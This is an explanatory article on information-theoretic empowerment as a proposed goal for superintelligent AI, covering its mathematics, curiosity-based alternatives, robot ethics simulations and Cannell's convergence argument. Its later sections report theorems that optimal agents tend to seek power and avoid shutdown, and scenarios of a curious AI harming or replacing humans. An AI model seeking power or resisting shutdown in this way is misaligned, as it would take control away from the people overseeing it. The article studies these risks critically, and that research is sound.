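# Maximising Empowerment for All Agents as a Goal for Superintelligent AI

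## What empowerment measures

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next, regardless of what the agent wants. A person in an unlocked house has more empowerment than the same person in a locked cell, wherever they want to go. Some researchers have therefore proposed empowerment as a goal for very capable AI systems, which could then help people without first learning their values. In the broadest version of the proposal, the system would increase the empowerment of every agent, including humans and AI systems. Would that goal make sense, and would people be safe around a system that pursued it?

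The goal is coherent if empowerment has a definite value for each agent, many agents can have a lot of it at once, and it ranks possible futures consistently, so that the system never prefers future A to B, B to C and C to A. The goal is safe if a system pursuing it would not harm the people it serves, override their choices or escape their control. A coherent goal may still be unsafe, because a well-defined quantity can be a terrible thing to maximise. Both properties depend on exactly how empowerment is defined, and the definition requires a little information theory.

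### Actions, states and bits

An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a bacterium. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state that depends on both the action and everything else going on. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions.

Influence shows up as a link between actions and later states, so one needs a way to measure uncertainty and then a way to measure how far knowledge of the action reduces it. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. If X can take several values x, each with probability p(x), its entropy is

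H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pin one of them down. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result, and a certain outcome has none.

Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning something else. Between an action A and a later state S′ it is

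I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where the last term is the uncertainty about the later state that remains once one knows the action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda on rewards that come from inside the agent, glosses the two terms in practical language: the first is large when the agent can end up in many different states, and the second is small when each action has a predictable result. A roulette wheel has varied outcomes, but the way the gambler leans on the table explains none of them, so the mutual information there is zero.

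This number still depends on the agent's habits. Someone who always presses the same button transmits nothing by pressing it, however good the other buttons are. To capture what the agent could do, one searches over every possible way of mixing the actions and keeps the highest value. Communication engineers call that maximum the channel capacity, and they use it for the most information a noisy telephone line can reliably carry. Empowerment treats the world itself as the line, with actions going in at one end and later states coming out at the other:

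E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the available actions, or over whole sequences of them.

Suppose a person faces four buttons, each of which opens the way to a different room. Pressing each button a quarter of the time makes the four rooms equally likely, and the button completely determines the room, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the buttons led to the same room, pressing all four equally often would reach the shared room half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, which comes to 1.5 bits. The best mix gives each of the three rooms a one-third chance, so empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, the same as with three buttons that lead to different rooms. In a world without chance, empowerment is always the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states that the agent can bring about,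 so an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same result has zero empowerment.

The counting rule fails when there is noise, so the full formula is needed. Suppose a lamp has a switch with two positions, and one time in ten the lamp does the opposite of what it should. If the person uses both positions equally often, the lamp is on half the time, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the switch's position still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. The difference is 0.53 bits, so a 10 per cent error rate removes nearly half of the person's influence. At 50 per cent the score is zero. At 100 per cent it is 1 bit again, because the formula does not account for what the person meant to happen, and a lamp that always does the opposite is as controllable as one that always works correctly.

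### Where the idea came from

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They were looking for a single utility function, a number for how good a situation is, that would serve any creature in any niche. Feedback from evolution is slow and sparse because it comes mostly through death, and they suspected that organisms have some more local guide. Their companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), gives examples. A high sugar concentration gives a bacterium a longer life and more places to go, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money in the bank gives a person more opportunities. Each is specific to one kind of creature, but all three amount to having more options. Othello players had found something similar with "mobility", the number of legal moves open to a player,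 which is a good rough guide to who is winning. Counting moves is too crude in general, since several moves may lead to the same result and one move may have different results at different times, but channel capacity accounts for both problems.

In the original definition, the channel ends at the agent's own sensors, so control that the agent cannot perceive does not count. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it. Turning a page with the left hand or the right counts as one outcome if only the visible page matters, but as two if the feeling in the hands also matters.

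The choice of sensors can change an agent's empowerment considerably. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an open grid where it could step in four directions or stand still. It could reach 61 cells in five steps, which gave it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. They then added a box that the agent could push. When the agent could see the box, its empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because it could end in the same cell with the box in different positions. When it could not see the box, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, although its physical abilities were the same.

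Later work often assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so the formula above is written in terms of states, but someone has to decide which features of the state count. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent can otherwise score highly by disturbing things that are controllable but meaningless. In their experiments with the survival game Crafter, they counted only the agent's inventory. They deliberately left out health and hunger, since precise control over one's health would include being able to lower it. Empowerment is therefore well defined once someone has chosen which differences matter, but that choice can't be derived from the mathematics.

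In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani of the Hertfordshire group also hypothesise that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. They compare this drive to pain, which makes a burnt animal back away from the fire without working out how burns affect its chances of survival. A taste for keeping options open might likewise stand in for such a calculation. The drive would also make animals averse to death, because all actions have the same effect for a dead animal and its empowerment is therefore zero. In the weak version of the hypothesis, organisms only act as if they were maximising empowerment, perhaps through some approximation. In the strong version they compute it, but Salge and colleagues do not put that version forward for biology.

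The evidence for empowerment comes mostly from simulations. Programs that maximise it have kept a pole balanced on a moving cart and found the central squares of a maze without being instructed to do either, so the measure can produce sensible behaviour in those settings. The simulations don't establish that animals work this way, and Salge and colleagues acknowledge that the work so far is not a conclusive argument.

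### How far ahead to look

The formula needs a horizon, which is the number of steps between the first action and the measured state. Changing the horizon can change which situation looks best. For example, a person might choose between a hall and a landing. The hall has four buttons, each leading to a different closet where nothing further can happen. The landing has two buttons, each leading to another hall with four buttons that open onto four different rooms. With a horizon of one step, the first hall scores 2 bits and the landing scores 1. With a horizon of two steps, the first hall still scores 2 bits because the person is stuck in one of four closets, but the landing scores 3 because it leads to eight different rooms. An AI system helping this person would steer towards the first hall on the shorter horizon and towards the landing on the longer one.

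The first maze experiments show the same sensitivity. On a ten-by-ten grid with internal walls, Klyubin and colleagues computed the score of every square at several horizons. With one step, the scores ran from 1 to 2.32 bits and depended only on the walls next to the agent, so a square in a small closed room could score as high as one in an open field. With ten steps, they ran from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the high-scoring squares were roughly those with the shortest average distance to everywhere else. An object affects the score only when it comes within reach. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), the follow-up to the 2005 papers, describes a jump in the score at that point.

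Looking more steps ahead can also make the ranking disappear. With a hundred steps, the agent can reach any of the maze's 100 squares from any other, so every square scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another. They conclude that a useful empowerment map needs limits on what the agent can sense and do, but they leave open what those limits should be.

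Some recent work replaces the fixed horizon with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later outcomes count relative to earlier ones. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) measures the state at a random stopping time, and the discount factor sets the average wait, which is about ten steps at 0.9 and about a hundred at 0.99. This smooths out the jumps, but someone still has to choose the discount factor.

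Researchers also differ on whether the agent may react along the way. The early papers use "open-loop" action sequences, which the agent picks in advance and carries out without observing the results. In the "closed-loop" form, the agent can look at the state after each step and adjust, which is closer to how people behave and never gives a lower score. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the closed-loop form and measures the whole path through the states instead of the endpoint, so two routes to the same room can count as two outcomes. These differences make empowerment values in bits hard to compare across papers.

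### What it is easy to confuse with empowerment

Many experiments compute effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the actions an agent takes under its policy and the later states. It uses the formula above without the maximum. In the rewired panel, a person who presses all four buttons equally often has an effective empowerment of 1.5 bits and an empowerment of 1.58. A person who always presses the first button has an effective empowerment of zero but still has 1.58 bits of empowerment. Ji and colleagues, who trace the distinction to work by Capdepuy, illustrate it with a hiker. A hiker who maximises empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there, while one who maximises effective empowerment from the peak walks down, taking different trails on different days.

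Effective empowerment, which takes the agents' policies as given, is easy to confuse with maximum empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak et al., 2025) trains simulated assistants to increase a user's effective empowerment. It illustrates the measure with two agents locked in separate rooms, one with a key, and gives the key-holder the higher score even if it chooses not to leave. That is correct for maximum empowerment, but under the paper's formula for effective empowerment, a key that its owner never uses adds nothing. When effective empowerment falls in an experiment, the person may have lost options or may only have settled into a routine.

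A state is reachable if it can occur, whoever causes it. When an agent acts alone in a world without chance, the reachable states are exactly those it can bring about, so reachability and empowerment agree. They can differ once others act too. Suppose an attendant runs a lift on a fixed timetable and has disconnected the passengers' buttons. A passenger will visit all four floors during the day, so every floor remains reachable, but pressing the buttons changes nothing and the passenger's empowerment over the lift is zero. Yang and colleagues chose an empowerment measure because an assistant can weaken the link between a person's actions and what follows while every state stays reachable, and a check on reachability alone would miss the loss.

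In everyday speech, to empower people is to give them rights, authority or confidence, and usually to help them run their own lives. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) describes autonomy as a system's capacity to govern itself by its own norms, before turning to the formal measure. That measure involves no norms, and even a bacterium has some empowerment. Four doors to empty rooms that differ only in paint colour give an agent 2 bits, the same as four doors to a clinic, a school, a workplace and a home. The measure doesn't involve goals either, which is the main contrast that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues draw with the human power metric, an alternative based on how many possible goals a person could attain and how reliably. Because empowerment is logarithmic, going from one option to two adds 1 bit, the same as going from a thousand to two thousand.

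### Computing it

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm calculates empowerment exactly in small worlds. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then measures how much each sequence's results differ from the average result, shifts probability towards the sequences that differ most, and repeats until the score stops changing. The method becomes harder to use as sequences get longer, because there are so many of them. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that |A| actions and n steps give |A|ⁿ sequences, so each further step multiplies the work by the number of actions. The maze agent has five actions, which makes nearly ten million sequences at ten steps and about 95 trillion at twenty. To move towards high scores, an agent has to repeat the calculation for every state it might visit.

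For larger worlds, researchers estimate empowerment. One family of methods, which began with work by Mohamed and Rezende in 2015, trains a neural network to predict from an outcome which actions led to it. The better the predictions, the more information the outcome contains about the actions, and the network's success gives a lower bound on empowerment. Ji, Lin and colleagues apply the same idea to skills, which are patterns of behaviour that react to circumstances. Their program learns a set of skills, estimates how easily they can be told apart by their results from a given starting state, and trains a second policy to seek states where that estimate is high. In Crafter, where the agent receives 1,345 numbers at each step and has 17 actions, the resulting agents made tools and built houses at night when enemies appeared.

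This kind of estimate is at best a lower bound, and it may fall further below the true value in some states than in others. A state may score low because it offers little control, or because the program hasn't yet learned the skills to make use of it. A system that compared two people's empowerment this way could rank them in the wrong order just because it had a better model of one of them.

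## Curiosity, variety and empowerment as proposed goals for AI

An alignment target is what designers want an AI system to pursue or respect. Human values are the obvious candidate, but they are hard to write down or to teach. Anyone writing a list has to decide whose values to include and has to use words like "harm", whose meaning courts still argue about. Teaching by example requires many human judgements of good and bad behaviour, known as reward labels, and the system may learn something that fits the examples but not the values they were meant to teach.

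Intrinsic motivation appears to avoid both problems, because a program can calculate an objective such as curiosity or empowerment from an agent's own interaction with the world. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) lists what such objectives usually have in common: they don't depend on a task, the agent can compute them from its own viewpoint, and they carry over from one robot body to another with little tuning. But researchers mostly developed them to get machines to explore and learn without a task. Making one the final goal of a very capable system is a much larger step, because the formula then has to rank every future the system could bring about.

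### Curiosity and compression

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives curiosity a precise form. His agent stores everything it has sensed and done, and it keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. Any regularity helps. Newton's law of gravity, for example, replaces a long table of falling apples with a short rule. Whenever the agent finds a shorter encoding, it receives a reward in proportion to the bits it has saved:

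reward = L_old(history) − L_new(history)

Here L is the length of the encoded record before and after the improvement. Suppose a robot has recorded 10,000 times whether a lamp was on or off, at one bit per reading. If it notices that the lamp comes on at every third reading, it can replace the record with a rule of perhaps 100 bits, for a reward of 9,900 bits. After that the lamp is boring because the robot has nothing left to compress, and a dark room soon becomes boring for the same reason. Television static is boring because studying it never shortens the record.

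In this theory, data are beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, and interesting while the description is still getting shorter. Schmidhuber uses the idea to explain science, music and jokes. In *Position*, Schmidhuber and Herrmann have since defined interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from engaging further with something.

The theory is partly a recommendation, since Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention*, postulates that intelligent agents "function or should function" this way. In the 2008 paper, though, curiosity mainly helps agents that have other goals and rarely receive rewards for them, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

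He also presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI that The New Atlantis (2009) covered. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, was in the audience and by his own account objected to compression progress as a goal for AI. He described a device that encrypts a very regular string of ones and zeros with a random key, then reveals the key. A million zeros encrypted with a 256-bit key look like a million random bits. Once the agent has the key, it can describe them with the key and a short rule, saving nearly a million bits. The device can then start again with a new key. Knowing the trick doesn't help the agent compress the next string before the key arrives, so if the reward simply counts bits saved, the agent can keep earning it this way indefinitely.

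Science and art score well on compression progress, and the activities we admire may well score higher than other things people ordinarily do. But a superintelligent system would score highest by building encryption devices. A designer who rewrote the formula to exclude them would then have to anticipate the next unwelcome way to score highest, and would need human values to recognise it as unwelcome.

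Elon Musk proposed a less formal version in July 2023 for his new company, xAI. He thought a "maximally curious" and truthful AI was probably the safest kind, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He added that the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids combined were probably less interesting than humanity. He preferred this approach to programming morality into the system, which would mean choosing whose morality to use.

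Even if Musk is right that humanity is more interesting than asteroids, a curious superintelligence would also compare humanity as it is now with everything else it could make from the same resources. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity is rarely good for the flies. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might need fewer resources to learn from simulations. It could also lose interest, like the researchers who built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened and went back to other experiments. Schmidhuber's theory implies this too, because an agent that fully understood humanity could make no further compression progress by studying it.

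Alexander also suggests that a curious AI might replace humans with random noise, which is more complex by some definitions. An AI rewarded for compression progress would not do this, because noise would give it no reward, but it might replace humans with the encryption device instead.

It may also be hard to make an AI curious in the intended sense. Alexander imagines a system that passes every test by exploring Guatemalan jungles and the moons of Neptune, but has actually learned to maximise its knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might empty the solar system so that there was nothing left to be uncertain about. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* concludes that maximal curiosity is about as hard to instil as human values and would not produce a good outcome. If so, the main reason for choosing curiosity as a goal, that it seemed easier to specify, no longer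 holds.

### Variety of states

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* proposes that AI should empower people because very different long-term goals call for similar means. A reader who replied in 2023 worried that such an AI would stop people from making choices that reduced their power, such as withdrawing to live in the mountains. The reader proposed a broader goal for the AI, which was to maximise the diversity of states in the universe over its whole past and future, and to check whether each action gives more options to the greatest number of beings.

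Diversity here depends on how different the states are from one another as well as how many there are. A cat and a chair contribute more than a cat and a dog, and the sequence 0123456789 is more diverse than 1010101010. The proposal also gives weight to how many different changes a system can cause. It is meant to protect ecosystems, because some forms of life can only arise through a long history that nobody can speed up, and destroying them now would prevent every state that might have followed. The same caution gives an AI a reason to leave a hermit alone when it can't tell whether the hermit's retreat to the mountains will reduce diversity in the long run.

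Deciding which differences count is difficult. If every physical difference counts equally, a tray of a thousand coins has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, far more than the number of ways a town could organise its affairs, and an AI could add variety indefinitely by shuffling coins. Counting only meaningful differences requires someone to say what is meaningful, so a list of human values is still needed, now to define the distance between states. Even a sensible measure would give credit for terrible things, since a world with an extra disease is in one respect more varied.

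The proposal also combines two quantities, diversity and options, that don't always increase together. A universe may pass through a great variety of states while nobody in it has any choice about them, like the passengers in the lift with disconnected buttons. Giving beings options requires a measure of what each can bring about, which is what empowerment measures. The proposal is informal and has no formula for trading diversity against options.

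### Empowerment in place of Asimov's laws

Empowerment has received more technical work as a guide to how robots should treat people. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story, require a robot to protect humans from harm, obey their orders and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Robots can't reliably interpret these laws, and people disagree about what they mean. Salge and Polani therefore replace each law with a channel capacity. They call this capacity transfer empowerment when the channel runs from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors.

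| Asimov's law | What the robot increases | Whose actions → whose sensors | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: protect humans | Human empowerment | Human → human | Removes threats and keeps out of the person's way |
| Second: obey humans | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Human → robot | Stays where the person can affect it and reacts predictably |
| Third: preserve itself | Robot empowerment | Robot → robot | Avoids damage and getting stuck |

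In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. The robot therefore has a reason to block the laser without being given a rule about lasers, but only when the person is near enough to use the opening. The person's empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside them, because it is in the way.

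Another simulation shows why the robot's own empowerment is not enough. The robot shuts down automatically when a person comes too close, so its empowerment falls to zero there and it has a reason to keep away from people. Transfer empowerment gives the robot a reason to approach, because this measure is higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, where the person can stop the robot or leave it running by taking a step. The robot's own empowerment begins to drop in the same ring, because the person's control over the robot's position reduces the robot's own control.

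Transfer empowerment, the substitute for obedience, is looser than Asimov's law. It rises if the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them, and the person could then learn to steer the robot with gestures. But the calculation only requires the robot to respond consistently, so a robot that reliably did the opposite of every order would score as well as an obedient one.

Salge and Polani do not offer the three quantities as a complete ethics, and they treat them as secondary to whatever job the robot has. They name several gaps:

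- The robot has to recognise people and model what they can sense and do. The choice of human sensors in the model affects which human abilities the robot protects.
- With a short horizon, the robot might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would miss slow harms. Environmental laws restrict what people may do now in order to prevent damage later, and a short-sighted robot would count only the restriction.
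- The weights are unsettled. Under a strict ranking, human empowerment would override everything else, because the robot could nearly always raise it a little further. A weighted sum avoids this, but nobody has derived the right weights.
- The calculation is open-loop, so it can't represent agents who react to one another.

They suggest that the weights might not need to be set explicitly if the horizon is long enough. A robot that cared only about human empowerment would then have a reason to preserve itself and stay responsive, because a broken robot can't help anyone. Their simulations do not test this conjecture.

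### Companions in a game

In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, tried a similar mixture in a simple dungeon game. Their computer-controlled companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment

Transfer empowerment here measures how much the companion's actions can affect what the player perceives. Salge and Polani later preferred to measure influence in the opposite direction, because a robot that maximises its influence over a person may have a reason to take control away from that person.

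The companion looks two moves ahead and has no instructions about helping. It still shot enemies who threatened the player. It followed the player through a narrow corridor that it would have avoided for its own sake, and it tended to stand diagonally from the player, where it didn't block the way. When enemies threatened both of them and the player could survive a hit, the companion saved itself first and then killed the player's attacker. When the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself.

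Getting this behaviour took two changes, one of which dealt with injuries. Characters in the game could move and shoot as well when badly injured as when healthy, so the companion ignored the player's injuries unless it could look far enough ahead to predict the player's death. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made an injured character's actions more likely to fail. An injury that hurt the player without limiting their actions would still have left the score unchanged, so loss of control is at best a partial substitute for the "harm" in Asimov's First Law.

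The companion also ran away from the player, because its model treated every action the player could take as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The researchers, who had already chosen the weights by trial and error, added a trust rule that removed such fatal actions from the calculation. The evidence is therefore a handful of hand-built scenes in which a tuned system behaved well. The researchers postponed tests of how people enjoy playing with it.

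*New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018) applies the same method to enemies, which increase their own empowerment and decrease the player's, so changing the sign on the player's empowerment turns a companion into an adversary. According to the paper, the method should work in any game where progress towards a goal brings more options and influence. Most games are like this, because players collect weapons and resources. Outside games, people often pursue goals that leave them with fewer options, such as raising a child or keeping a promise.

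### What developers have adopted

Musk's plan for xAI is probably the closest a frontier developer has come to adopting one of these goals as its route to safety. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, recounts that after xAI told its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is evidence that xAI could not reliably produce the behaviour it wanted, which would be a problem for any target. The supplement also objects to the target itself, arguing that a superintelligence devoted to truth would be lethal because happy, healthy and free humans are not an efficient means of producing truths.

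Two other developers mention empowerment in a looser sense. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behaviour, included empowering developers and users among the company's aims, but it also required models to follow instructions in order of authority and not to adopt goals of their own. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should support people's agency and respect choices it would not make itself, while also being honest, avoiding harm and not undermining human oversight. Neither document calls for a model to calculate or maximise anyone's empowerment.

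## The argument that long-term goals converge on empowerment

Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the most direct case for empowerment as an alignment target. It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and control. Writers on AI risk usually see this as a danger, because an AI with almost any goal might then try to take control away from people. Cannell agrees but thinks instrumental convergence could also make AI easier to align.

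### Cannell's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Nearly all long-term goals require control first. Someone who wants to cure a disease, found a city or write operas for a thousand years must first stay alive and gain knowledge, wealth and allies.
2. Human values are uncertain, and they drift. If an AI learns them slightly wrong today, its error will grow as people change.
3. The best plan for unknown future values is therefore the plan that maximises empowerment.
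4. An AI therefore doesn't need to learn our values, and can simply empower us.

Cannell also states the third step as a limit:

lim (γ → 1) f(Σ γᵗ P(wₜ)) ≈ f(Σ γᵗ V(wₜ))

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V measures how good that state is by the person's true values, P measures the person's power in it, and γ is the discount factor. The function f stands for a planner that finds the course of action with the highest total. As γ approaches 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, and the best plan for gaining power should be the same as the best plan for the person's values. Cannell claims this for a wide class of values that seems to include or overlap the human range. P and V can give quite different numbers, as long as they lead to the same actions.

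The title includes "almost" because empowerment doesn't cover short-term values. An expensive meal eaten alone brings only pleasure, so an AI that maximised long-term empowerment would always advise against it. Cannell would therefore have the AI learn people's short-term values separately and use empowerment for the long term. He expects short-term values to be much easier to learn than long-term ones.

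He also sees a practical advantage. A capable AI would probably need to estimate its own empowerment and model other agents, so a system that empowers others would differ from a selfish one mainly in whose empowerment it counts, though the two would behave alike at first. As early evidence he cites an experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, in which a simulated assistant tried to keep many states within reach of another agent, the leader, without knowing what the leader wanted. The assistant opened a door for the leader. When a large reward lay at the end of a tunnel, an assistant that planned far enough ahead moved out of the way, but one with a shorter horizon blocked the tunnel because the leader would have had few options inside it. In this small simulated world, planning further ahead brought the assistant's plan closer to what the leader wanted.

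### Do most goals favour control?

The first premise has some mathematics behind it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study agents in a Markov decision process, a model in which the present state and the agent's action fix the odds of the next state. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is to be there, and so represents a goal. They define POWER, in capitals, as the average value the agent could attain over a distribution of reward functions:

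POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, and V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward an agent starting in state s could collect under it. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent cannot control where it starts. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can choose among three actions. The first shuts it down permanently. The second leads to a left-hand room with two spots, only one of which it can stay in, and the third leads to a right-hand room where it can stay in either of two spots. Turner and colleagues draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room, it can stay in the better spot, and the higher of two random rewards averages 2/3. The left-hand room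 averages about 0.59 with a discount factor of 0.9, because the agent can occupy the second spot only every other step.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, for most distributions of reward, one state has at least as much POWER as another if its options contain a copy of the other's. Under some further conditions, the action that leads to the larger set of options is also optimal at least as often. "Most" has a technical meaning here, based on taking a reward function and reassigning the same rewards to different states in every possible way. For example, a goal might give 3 points to shutdown, 1 point to a spot in the right-hand room and at most 2 to anything else. It favours shutdown, but if the 3 and the 1 change places, it favours the right-hand room. For every arrangement that favours the smaller set of options, a swap of this kind produces one that favours the larger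 set, so the arrangements that favour the smaller set are never a majority.

Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about its long-run average reward (the limit of extreme patience), then under most goals it does best not to end up in any given dead end. Shutdown is usually a dead end, so such agents tend to avoid it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the result for the fork from at least half of the rearrangements to at least three-quarters, roughly because the agent can stay put in four states and only one of them is shutdown. In a larger world the share could be much more lopsided, and perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

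These results assume that the agent behaves optimally, that the number of states is finite, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that its goal takes the form of rewards that add up over time. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates the theorems, then extends the theory to policies that real systems learn. The count also gives every rearrangement equal weight, although Turner and colleagues point out that some may be more likely than others in practice.

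Even when all their conditions hold, the theorems do not prove Cannell's limit claim. They show which set of options suits more goals, but his claim requires the whole plan for empowerment to match the whole plan for a particular person's values. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment where seeking POWER is a detour for most goals. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few goals that benefit greatly can raise it even when most goals are better served elsewhere.

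POWER also differs from empowerment in that it depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state, but its empowerment is zero.

The two measures also grow at different rates. If an agent can move to any of n states and stay there, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, its POWER is n/(n + 1) and its empowerment is log₂ n. Doubling the options always adds 1 bit to empowerment, but it adds about 0.17 to POWER when the agent starts with one option and only about 0.0005 when it starts with 1,000. The theorems therefore give people a reason to want several options, but much less reason to keep adding more, as an empowerment maximiser would.

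### From helpful to worth maximising

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems don't support the fear that AI systems will take over. His first objection is that writers move too quickly from claiming that power helps with many goals to claiming that many agents will pursue it, and then that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

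Cannell's argument makes a similar jump, from the claim that control helps people with most of their goals to the claim that the best plan for them maximises control. The second claim is true only if nothing they care about is worth giving up some control for. Thorstad's objection is about the goals AI systems will have, but it applies at least as well to people, who clearly have many goals at once.

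His second objection is to counting states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, so offering it to AI systems would make them safe. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would see that the states are nearly the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. An AI that maximises human empowerment has the same problem, since a person in a Dreamland of 1,000 states has nearly 10 bits of empowerment unless someone has told the AI that the differences between sheep don't matter.

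Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent's actual goals by rearranging them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those acts would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more rearrangements that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. Human values are not a random shuffle of rewards among states either, so a result that holds for most shuffles may not hold for them.

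Some convergence survives this criticism. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) reports a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that, if one assumes little about an AI's designers, only a few means are convergent: preserving options, preserving one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. A tendency to preserve options helps Cannell's argument, but Thorstad notes that it is weaker than a tendency to maximise the chance of keeping them, and Cannell needs something closer to the stronger tendency.

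### What follows from not knowing people's values

The second premise is plausible, since people's values do change and nobody can predict them a thousand years ahead. But it is awkward to combine with the first. If agents tend to preserve their current goals, as in Gallow's list, people with long-term goals have a reason to care which values their descendants end up with. A commenter on Cannell's essay similarly objects that the values most likely to drift also decide what kind of civilisation fills the future, so people don't want an AI to treat every possible drift as equally good.

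Cannell's third premise depends on errors compounding in a forecast of someone's values, so that a careful forecast eventually becomes a maximum-entropy distribution, the least informative one available. He holds that maximising empowerment is then equivalent to doing as well as possible on average across that distribution, at least for a wide class of values.

A simple gamble gives a counterexample. Suppose an AI can either give a person access to ten rooms or toss a coin that gives them access to 1,000 rooms on heads and one on tails. The person will settle in the room they like best. The coin toss has higher expected empowerment, at 4.98 bits compared with 3.32 for the ten rooms. But suppose each room's value to the person is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, which Turner and colleagues identify as the maximum-entropy case. The best of ten rooms is then worth 0.91 on average,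 while the coin toss is worth 0.75, so the AI should choose the ten rooms.

The coin toss becomes the better choice if the person likes exactly one of the 1,000 rooms and it could be any of them. The ten rooms have a 1 per cent chance of including that room, while the coin toss has about a 50 per cent chance of giving access to it. In both cases the AI has no idea which room the person prefers. To choose between the options, it needs to know whether a fairly good room is nearly as good to them as the best one, which is a fact about their values.

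Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a more general result by dropping Turner's assumption that rewards add up over time and letting the agent have any ranking of final outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws the ranking at random with no bias towards any outcome, and counts a means as convergent if an agent with random goals would probably pursue it. Power is convergent in this sense. But neither power nor any other convergent means can rank every pair of options, so in many situations power's usefulness doesn't predict what an agent will do.

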